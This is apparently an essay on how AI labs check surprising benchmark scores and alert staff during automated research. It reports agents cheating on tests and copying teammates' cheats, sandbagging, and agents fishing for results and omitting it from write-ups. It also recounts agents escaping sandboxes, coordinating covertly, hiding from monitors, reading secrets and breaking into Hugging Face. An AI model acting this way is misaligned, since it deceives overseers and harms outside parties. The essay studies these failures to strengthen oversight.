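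Chance matters because agents select the best of many runs. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 300 tasks will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Among 200 such models, four or five would score above 30%, and the best would typically score about 32%. Agents that build on the top-scoring recipe will therefore often be building on a lucky result, although luck cannot explain a score of 61%.

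Finally, the experiment that ran may differ from the one the team forecast. An agent fixing an unrelated problem might lengthen the time limit or switch on internet access. The higher score could be genuine, but the forecast would no longer apply to it. Agents also change the research itself. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, ran four research projects with a team of agents, which tended to swap a difficult method for a simpler one when they got stuck, and sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. Three of the four projects failed. The agents used 2025 models, and current ones are much better, but comparing the code with the plan still takes little effort.

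### A checking order

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks. The times below are rough and depend on the test.

| Check | What it can expose | Who can do it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score from the saved answers with a separate scoring program | Scoring bugs | A program | Minutes |
| Compare the prompt, tools, time limit and model file with those in the forecast | Changed conditions | A program | Minutes |
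| Run the test on an older model with a known score | Bugs and leaks that affect every model | A program | An hour or so |
| Read the logs of successful attempts | Cheating and leaked answers | An AI monitor, then a person | Minutes to hours |
| Repeat the experiment with fresh agents and new random choices | Chance | A program | Hours |
| Search the training data for the test's tasks, then try unpublished tasks | Memorised answers | A program for the search, people for the new tasks | Hours to days |
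| Ask an outside group to test the model | Mistakes the whole laboratory shares | People | Weeks |

The first three checks need no judgement, so a program could run them before alerting anyone. Rerunning the test on an older model is especially useful. If last month's model also jumps from 20% to 55%, the team can investigate the test instead of the new model.

Checking for cheating takes judgement, but a person may need to read only a few logs. The overnight model passed 183 of the 300 tasks (61%), 108 more than expected. If cheating explains the whole excess, 59% of the successes are cheats, and a person who reads the logs of five randomly chosen successes has about a 1% chance of seeing no cheats. This assumes the reader can recognise a cheat, which is getting harder.

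AI monitors can read every transcript, but researchers disagree on how far to trust them. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found an AI judge highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating in programming tasks, while hidden extra tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both AI judges and human inspection potentially unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Planted loopholes reliably measure how readily a model cheats, but they can't show that a particular score is legitimate, because the model may have found a different loophole. AISI treats its monitor's counts as a lower bound and has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes. Asking the model can't replace these checks, because when AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they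 called the behaviour wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Repeating the run is easy to automate. AISI has released a tool called optstop that repeats a test until the results are precise enough. But the agents that do the repeat must not have seen the first result. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed agents a shared record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. Clearing the record was not enough to prevent this. On a new task with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record. A laboratory therefore needs new agents for the repeat as well as a clean workspace.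 Even then, a third of the new agents might rediscover the cheat for themselves, so a successful repeat rules out little other than luck.

### How much the model matters

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the other models' rates, the highest of which is 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

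A made-up example shows how this changes the odds. Suppose that in every 1,000 experiments, one produces a real jump and two produce false jumps because of bugs. Suppose also that one in ten runs with cheating inflates the score enough to look like a jump. The last column shows the odds after a log review that catches 95% of the cheats and never rejects a real jump.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance a jump is real | Chance after log review |
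|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 14% | 31% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 9% | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5% | 25% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 1.9% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.5% | 16% |

With GPT-6.2 Astra, most false jumps come from bugs, so reading logs adds little and the team should concentrate on the scoring code. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, a jump that passes log review is about ten times as likely to be real, so the team may want to review logs first.

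These rates are only a starting point. Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, has a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition includes crossing boundaries in ways that may not raise a score, such as deleting another team's file to free up disk space. The company tests released models on ordinary tasks, whereas a laboratory usually tests an unfinished model, perhaps on a hacking test that is more likely to elicit cheating. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model with the lowest cheating rate, made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A laboratory should measure the cheating rate of its own models on its own tests, and repeat the measurement after any change to reinforcement learning.

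### Scores that are too low

A test can also miss an ability that the model has. This error gets less attention because nobody receives an alert when an ability does not show up. Usually the test failed to bring out everything the model can do. The model may have run out of time, lacked a tool, or refused a task because of its safeguards. AISI plots progress through a simulated 32-step network attack against the number of tokens used (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with limits of up to 100 million tokens. A laboratory that tests thousands of checkpoints overnight will set much lower limits.

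A time limit could make a model seem less capable than it is, as results from AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, show. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, in a median of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took a median of 42.6 hours. With a one-day limit, at least half of those 11 runs would have failed.

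A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To do that, it would have to recognise that it is being tested, and some models can. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answer key to raise its score. A model could use the same recognition to lower its score. Researchers can look for hidden ability by briefly training a copy of the model on similar tasks. If its performance improves hugely, the model probably had the ability already.

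Teams should investigate scores far below forecast as well as those far above it, but this will still miss some hidden abilities. If a team bases its forecasts on earlier models that it also tested too briefly, a score that greatly understates a model's ability will be in the middle of the expected range. Teams should therefore occasionally give a few models a long, expensive test, with safeguards off, to see how much the quick tests underestimate them.

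### Confirm first or report early

A laboratory that gets a surprising score can finish its checks before reporting it, or report it immediately and retract it if it turns out to be wrong. The teams running Bing and the gravitational-wave detectors made opposite choices, both for good reasons.

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested displaying ad headlines on Bing differently. As GoodUI's *Test #133 on Bing.com* (2017) recounts, managers gave the idea a low priority, and it went untested for more than six months until an engineer decided to try it. Within hours a revenue alert went off, and this time the cause was a real increase rather than a bug. The change had raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly harming measures of user experience.

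A bug can produce the same kind of result. Kohavi (2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave people very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue also rose significantly, presumably because people had to keep trying. The experimenters could distinguish this result from the real improvement only by investigating both. They had time to do so, because delaying the better headlines by a week would have cost about $2 million, a small sum for Microsoft, and adopting a broken page would have been worse. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* explains that Bing ran hundreds of experiments at once and relied on alerts to find problems, because it could not test everything heavily beforehand. An automated research pipeline is in much the same position, except that a real jump in capability may be dangerous.

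Gravitational-wave astronomers have little time to check a signal before acting on it. The light from two colliding neutron stars can fade within days or even hours, so telescopes have to start searching quickly. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors, in the United States, Italy and Japan, send out an automatic preliminary alert, usually within minutes of the signal. People then examine the data and either confirm the alert or retract it. In the observing run from April 2019 to March 2020, LIGO and Virgo issued 80 public alerts and retracted 24. Later analysis failed to confirm some of the others. Astronomers accept losing some telescope time to false alerts because a late alert can make them miss the event entirely.

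A simple rule covers both cases. Let *p* be the chance that the result is real, *H* the harm a laboratory should expect if it waits for confirmation of a real result, and *C* the cost of a false report. Reporting early is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *p* is 15%, reporting immediately is justified when the harm from waiting would be at least about six times the harm from a false report. If a report only leads a researcher to spend half an hour looking at logs, almost any dangerous capability will meet that condition. Stopping a major training run is far more disruptive, so it needs either better evidence or a greater danger. The laboratory can therefore report early to the people who can check the result, tell them which checks are still missing, and ask for more evidence before taking more disruptive steps. For a jump in a hacking score, I would make the first report without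 waiting for the repeat run.

### The Astra determination

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026. Its August 7 announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that internal evaluations "over the past few days" had shown significant advances in the coding and hacking abilities of Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had concluded "last night", from these results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The company restricted work on the model and told the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

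A model can meet OpenAI's definition of "critical" in two ways. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. Proving either would take extensive testing. OpenAI instead asked whether its preliminary results were strong enough that it could no longer rule out that the model met the definition. Anyone who wants to carry on as before then has to show that the model lacks the ability.

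Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later provided outside evidence. It describes tests by a security company in which the model solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and hardware, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. These results confirm a sharp rise but leave room for doubt about the first part of the definition.

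AISI's results, published on December 1, bear more on the second part. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "critical" rating for both Astra models. The results also surprised the testers. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

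AISI's tests had limits because it switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also tested later versions than the one OpenAI had assessed in early August, so its results cannot show what that earlier version could do. They still suggest that OpenAI's suspicion was well founded, and the company would have had to wait almost four months for evidence of this quality.

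One successful call does not justify the standard, and there are serious objections to it. The fewer tests a laboratory runs, the less it can rule out, so it can meet the "cannot rule out" standard through ignorance alone. As models improve, the phrase may come to fit every new one and no longer help anyone decide what to do. A company that often holds back models on weak evidence may also fall behind companies that never run the tests. Axios noted that the decision could delay Astra's release, and that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

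The standard of evidence should depend on the consequences of the decision. OpenAI's finding led to tighter security and a partial pause, both of which the company could reverse. It did not have to prove that Astra was dangerous before putting it in a better sandbox. Gathering proof would also have meant running many more hacking tests under the old controls, only weeks after OpenAI's agents had escaped from such a test and attacked Hugging Face. The company based its decision partly on strong scores and expert opinion, though it published neither.

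The reply works for temporary precautions but is weaker for a long delay. A laboratory that uses such a low standard should say at the start which further tests it will run, by what date, and what result would lead it to withdraw the finding. OpenAI promised more testing, including by government agencies and outside groups, but its announcement gave no date and named no result that would clear the model. OpenAI did not need such a result to release the model. According to Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the critical threshold.

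## What an alert says and whether AI agents can be relied on to raise it

The agent's summary in the overnight example was accurate, but the agent didn't ask anyone for a decision, and it posted the summary to a board that only other agents would read before morning. An engineer who has just woken up needs a much shorter message with enough information to make a decision.

### The first alert

The on-call engineer might receive this at 2:20 a.m., after a program has run the two quickest checks:

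> Run 147 scored 61% on the hacking test at 2:00 a.m., far above the forecast of 20% to 30%. A separate scoring program gives the same score, and the test settings match the forecast. The log review, repeat run and comparison with an older model (due at 3:20) are not done. The worst plausible reading is that this model can break into real systems, including ours. Six follow-up runs are using the result, two of them on larger models. New runs from this recipe are stopped, but these six are still going. We need a decision by 3:00 a.m., when the first larger model begins its hacking test, on whether to stop the six.

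That is about 100 words and takes about 25 seconds to read. The alert has to include the forecast with the score because an engineer who has never run the test would learn little from 61% alone. Listing the missing checks is as important as listing the finished ones, because someone who reads only "score confirmed" may conclude that the ability is real when the model could still have copied the answers.

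An alert should include the worst plausible interpretation of a score because most flagged scores turn out to be errors, so an engineer given only the most likely explanation would nearly always have reason to go back to sleep. But if every alert warns of catastrophe, people will learn to skip that line. The researcher who writes the forecast could also write this line the day before, when there is time to think about what a model that scored 60% could do.

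The list of work already stopped keeps the engineer from assuming that someone else has dealt with the problem. The deadline should come from the pipeline's own schedule. Knowing that a larger model is scheduled to start hacking at 3:00 helps the engineer choose between reading logs for half an hour and stopping the work immediately, which "as soon as possible" does not.

The sample alert doesn't explain the jump. At 2:20 any explanation would be a guess, and a confident guess about better training data could persuade the engineer not to look further. No agent has to write the alert, because a program can copy the forecast, the score, the checks and the list of runs from the laboratory's records, and people can write the rest in advance.

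### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a software fault that its own systems had reported to staff 97 times. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order of October 2013, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that routed its customers' orders, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

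Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30 on August 1, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error in the order router, labeled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. In the 45 minutes after the opening, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse.

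Knight therefore had 89 minutes of warning. If the same text had gone to someone's pager, they would have read it but perhaps not understood it. "Disabled" sounds reassuring unless the reader knows that nothing should have been trying to use Power Peg. The emails also left out what could go wrong, what the reader was being asked to do, and by when. A useful alert would have read, "One of the eight servers is still running retired code and might send orders without limit at 9:30. Should we keep the router offline?"

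A software installation error is easier to describe than a surprising ability in a model, so an AI laboratory can't expect its alerts to be as definite as Knight's could have been. But it can easily repeat Knight's mistake if a program posts surprising scores to a channel that nobody has a duty to read.

### How much the summaries leave out

An alert is an extremely compressed summary of agents' work, and agents produce far more text than people could read to check it. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates the size of this gap. Ten thousand agents, each generating 1,000 tokens a second, would produce nearly 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand researchers reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week could read about 10^8 words a day. The agents would therefore produce roughly 10,000 times what the researchers could read. If computing power continues to double every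 seven months, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

The assumed speed is generous, but a hundredth of that output would still be about a hundred times too much to read. In the overnight batch, the 200 models make 60,000 attempts if the hacking test has 300 tasks. At 10,000 words of log per attempt, that is 600 million words, which would take Lermen's thousand researchers a full week to read. A 100-word alert compresses those logs by a factor of six million.

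Compression on this scale will probably happen in stages, with one agent summarizing each run, another summarizing the batch, and a third writing the morning report. If each stage has a 90% chance of keeping an important detail, the detail survives all three about 73% of the time. Which details are lost also depends on the agent's task. An agent that ranks recipes keeps whatever helps to rank them, so it would report a score of 61% as the best result and could leave out that the score was unexpected.

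Lermen argues that people will have to rely on automated overseers to choose what they read, and that nobody yet knows whether a trustworthy overseer is possible. Many current proposals depend on monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that neither people nor monitors can read.

Unexpected scores are easier to find than the amount of text suggests. A program can compare two numbers, such as 61 and 30, for every run, so nobody has to read or summarise 60,000 logs. Acts can't be found this way, because the evidence may be a few lines in one log, and a summariser that misses their importance will leave them out.

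### Comprehension audits

Brief alerts work only if the people who receive them know the project well enough to fill in the gaps. Some staff at the leading laboratories doubt that recipients still do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's R&D work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output.

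Their remedy, published in October, resembles the oral examination for a doctoral thesis. Expert auditors, preferably outsiders who have spent months inside the laboratory, choose a piece of work such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe. They study it without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The people responsible have to explain what they did, why they did it and what they found. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to produce answers. At least one of them has to give an adequate answer on each important aspect of the work.

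The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, based on what the team understood when it approved the work. After a failure, the team must pause development of that work and any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits to detect a general loss of understanding. If 25% of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The audits are much less likely to find one particular dangerous result. In a unit that completes 200 projects per quarter, 17 random audits have less than a 9% chance of including the project that produced it, and the audit would come long after the night in question.

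Audits could still show whether alerts are going to people who can use them. The grading covers how a team dealt with anomalies, so an auditor who picked the overnight recipe could ask who knew about the 61% when the 40 follow-up runs began, and the correct answer would be that nobody did. But the standard does not require a team to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, so a team could pass without knowing why the score had jumped. That exemption is sensible given the state of the science, though the cause of the jump is what an on-call engineer would most want to know.

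Bodkin and colleagues also report no trial of the proposed audit at an AI laboratory. To support the proposal, they cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to trust automation blindly.

### How well agents report their own experiments

If people see only what agents report, they rely on those agents to recognise important results. Epoch AI has tested models on its own research work, with staff grading the output by hand. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

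In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. This mistake would have been serious in an alert, because a decision-maker who saw only that write-up would have underestimated the models.

The November round again tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. A laboratory therefore can't infer from a model's general ability how well it will report research. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the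 key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason not to let an agent judge whether its own summary is adequate.

Picking out key findings is close to the skill a good alert requires, but Epoch AI tested ordinary research work and did not ask the models to watch for dangerous surprises. Comparing a score with a written forecast is also much better defined than deciding what is interesting, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks. The results are a reason not to let an agent decide unaided what matters in a batch, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that has a forecast and a rule for when to report.

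Another fault, which greater skill may not fix, is that agents can knowingly inflate their results without fully disclosing how. Owen and Bye found this when they asked agents to invent a training technique. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 struggled to make progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements. Sol's write-up left them out.

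Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups were not directly false, which makes this kind of reporting hard to catch. On the overnight hacking test, reporting only the best of ten reruns would typically inflate the score by about four percentage points. These agents were trying to show an improvement, and their omissions made their work look better. The test does not show whether an agent would also leave out a result that might halt its project.

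### Whether agents speak up

Vaid's experiments on cheating among agents come closer to that question because they included a way to report a problem. Each agent received a programming task with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and said that if an agent could not complete the task as specified, it should write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could report the fault, submit correct code that would fail the test, or cheat to pass.

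Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. But Vaid found that, under the same instructions, one accepted cheat in the team's record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra. An agent that cheats this way also hides the faulty test from anyone who looks only at the scores.

Small changes to the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. When Luna agents working alone read a sentence explaining that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents that did not see the sentence and had an empty team record, 4 of 68 cheated. A laboratory that finds its agents report faults reliably should test them again after editing their instructions. It should also test each new model, since Vaid notes that in another group's experiments Claude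 Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

An honest agent's warning influenced the other agents much more in the team chat than in the shared record. A note in the record, above the honest agent's code, had almost no effect: 78 of 84 agents cheated with the note and 81 of 84 without it. In a separate experiment, where the record did not label the cheat as accepted, a chat message cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Timing also mattered, since 82% of agents cheated after a chat warning if the record already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

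In the overnight example, ranking the 61% recipe first probably works much like an acceptance label. If the score might come from a cheat, the laboratory should directly warn the agents about to use the recipe before the recipe appears at the top of the board. A caution lower on the page may do nothing. This advice extends Vaid's findings from copied cheats to copied recipes, which nobody has tested in the same way.

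An agent could obey the rules in these experiments without reporting the fault. It may have submitted failing code without saying so, and the paper gives a full count of reports only for Opus 5.5. The fault also hindered the agent, so reporting it explained a failure. An agent that gets a surprisingly high score has no failure to explain, so it may have less reason to report. The experiments also didn't require any agent to decide whether to wake a person at 2 a.m. and risk a false alarm.

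Company programmes against insider threats give employees a legitimate way to raise grievances as an alternative to doing harm. Other researchers applied this idea to AI agents by adding an escalation channel to a simulated scenario, first built by Anthropic, in which a model can further its goal by blackmailing someone. Blackmail became much rarer when the channel guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Agents may therefore use a channel when it helps with a conflict they face. The agent that analysed the overnight batch had a high score and a ranking to write but faced no conflict, so it might never have considered using the channel.

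### Triggers on the raw results

A laboratory should therefore have a program compare every raw score with its forecast and send the alert, whatever the agent writes. Suppose such a program flags 90% of real jumps, the agent's summary mentions 70% of them, and their failures are unrelated. If the program reads only the summaries, it catches at most 63% of the jumps, because it cannot flag those the agent left out. If it reads the raw scores and the agent reports separately, together they catch 97%.

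To meet that condition, the scoring program has to write its results where agents can't edit them, and the team has to lock the forecast before the run starts. The log should include every attempt, so that ten reruns appear as ten runs rather than one good score. Agents should also have no way to change the trigger, which is harder to ensure at companies where agents write most of the code. Agents' actions need separate triggers based on network and access records, such as a rule that flags any connection from a sandbox to an outside address. OpenAI already has a monitoring system for its agents that can page staff.

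Triggers can detect only what someone thought to measure. A check on the share of empty answers would have caught Astra's mistake with the token limit, but a team would have had to think of that check beforehand. An agent can sometimes notice a fault that no rule covers, as Opus 5.5 did with the broken tests, so it should still have a direct way to reach a person. When an agent adds an explanation to an alert, the alert should label it as the agent's view and keep it separate from the measurements.

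Running the two systems side by side also lets a laboratory measure how reliably its agents report surprises. It can count how many of the results the program flags also appear as surprises in the agents' summaries. Since real jumps are rare, it could also plant false ones by giving an agent an altered score in an isolated copy of the pipeline. If the agent pointed out 35 of 50 planted jumps, the laboratory would estimate the agent's reporting rate at 70%, give or take 13 percentage points.

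## How people respond to alerts, and why some are dismissed

An alert can reach someone who understands it and still change nothing. The best-documented example comes from OpenAI. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. People at OpenAI had already seen signs of trouble at least three times, the first more than six weeks earlier.

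### OpenAI's warnings before the intrusion

Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report, published in late August. The hacking test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find software flaws and turn them into working attacks. Its agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they all fetched software packages from a shared server. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note on that server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a way for them to exchange messages.

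| Date | What people saw | Who saw it | What they decided | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI does not say | 46 days before the intrusion |
| June 27 | A scan of the internal network by agents | On-call staff, after an alert from a monitoring tool | The run did not need to stop | 14 days before |
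| July 5 | A failed server that agents had taken over | Incident responders and their leaders | Rebuild the server, then resume | 6 days before |
| July 19 | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Incident responders, after an alert from the same kind of tool | Stop the runs | 6 days after it ended |

The behaviour continued regardless of what the team did in May. The model that later led the intrusion was in training while agents had both the message board and a way onto the internet. OpenAI found afterwards that agents increasingly shared data with one another without permission over one of that model's training runs. Ignoring an early warning is especially harmful during training, because the model can learn the behaviour that set off the warning.

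On June 27 the responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They worked out that the agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route through the network, so they knew much of what the agents were doing two weeks before the intrusion. The responders advised letting the run continue, and OpenAI does not explain why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. One plausible explanation is that the alert looked like a sign that the test was working, since agents taking a hacking test are supposed to hack.

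Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic brought the server down. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement and reported the flaw to the software's developer. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, which on-call staff had identified eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on July 7. By the end of July 8, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

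The intrusion ran from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to find out whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, soon after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The response time was 54 days, measured from the observation in May.

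June 27 and July 5 also fell on weekends, when on-call staff usually have fewer colleagues to consult. OpenAI does not say whether that made a difference.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. It supports the company's timeline for early July: an outage on July 4, an investigation on July 5, a fresh server on July 6 and approval to restart on July 7. It also includes a transcript from June 26 in which the first agent believed to have taken control of the server comes across a message board, so the evidence was in the logs a day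 before the on-call staff gave their advice.

The investigators also measured how much activity OpenAI missed after the restart. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between July 7 and July 19. The attack began to wind down early on July 12, when many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but could not establish why. As far as anyone knows, it was not because someone had understood the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

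OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for the test's solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. If they are right, the earlier warnings look more serious, because agents trying to fool the scorer had reason to keep expanding their access, while agents looking for answers might stop once they had them.

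The investigation cannot show whether people handled those warnings well, because OpenAI's response was outside its scope. OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and could redact anything that was not public. Almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model. They acknowledged that some of their judgements in drafting were influenced because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says that such groups depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them.

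Nolan's article describes another possible warning. For about two months, agents used a nearly abandoned German programming wiki to swap tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors, making more than 15,000 edits. Moderators began deleting the pages in June. The independent researchers who found the edits say the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and they infer that staff had discovered it. OpenAI has confirmed the episode but has not confirmed when it learned of it. In September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company that the researchers' findings suggested it knew by June, and asked when it had learned that its agents might have used other sites too. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew its agents were coordinating on a public website before it restarted its evaluations.

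*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives about poor monitoring of models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time, and no one added security measures. If that account is right, the people who had to decide whether to stop a run worked for managers who had already said that speed came first.

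### Capability results mistaken for security faults

OpenAI appears to have treated the July 5 discovery as a fault in its server. It was also a capability result, because the agents had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a commercial product that nobody had asked them to attack. One such flaw falls far short of OpenAI's "critical" threshold, but the people who judge whether a threshold has been met would want to know about it. OpenAI's account does not mention anyone telling them before the evaluations resumed.

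The two earlier warnings also revealed abilities. In May, agents showed they could find one another and cooperate without any tool for doing so. By June 27, they could combine that cooperation with movement through a network. Comparing test scores with forecasts would not have caught either ability, because ExploitGym scores only whether an agent captures a piece of secret data from its target.

A security team that finds a flaw in a server can repair it and close the case. But if the model's ability to exploit the flaw was unexpected, the repair blocks only one way of using that ability, and someone has to ask what else such a model could get through. OpenAI had blocked the known route by July 6, and agents were using another within two days. In every security incident that involves an agent, responders could ask whether anyone expected the model to be able to do what it did. If nobody did,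 the case should also go to the people who assess capabilities.

The test scores did contain one clue, which was that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many of these are probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A program could easily flag tasks that no model has ever solved, and removing them would have taken away much of the agents' reason to look for another way to pass.

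### Judging the decisions fairly

In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. OpenAI's timeline lists only the alerts that turned out to matter. The on-call staff saw those alerts mixed in with others, and nobody outside the company knows how many similar ones had proved unimportant. Strange behaviour may also have become routine. Blumenthal's letter cites an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

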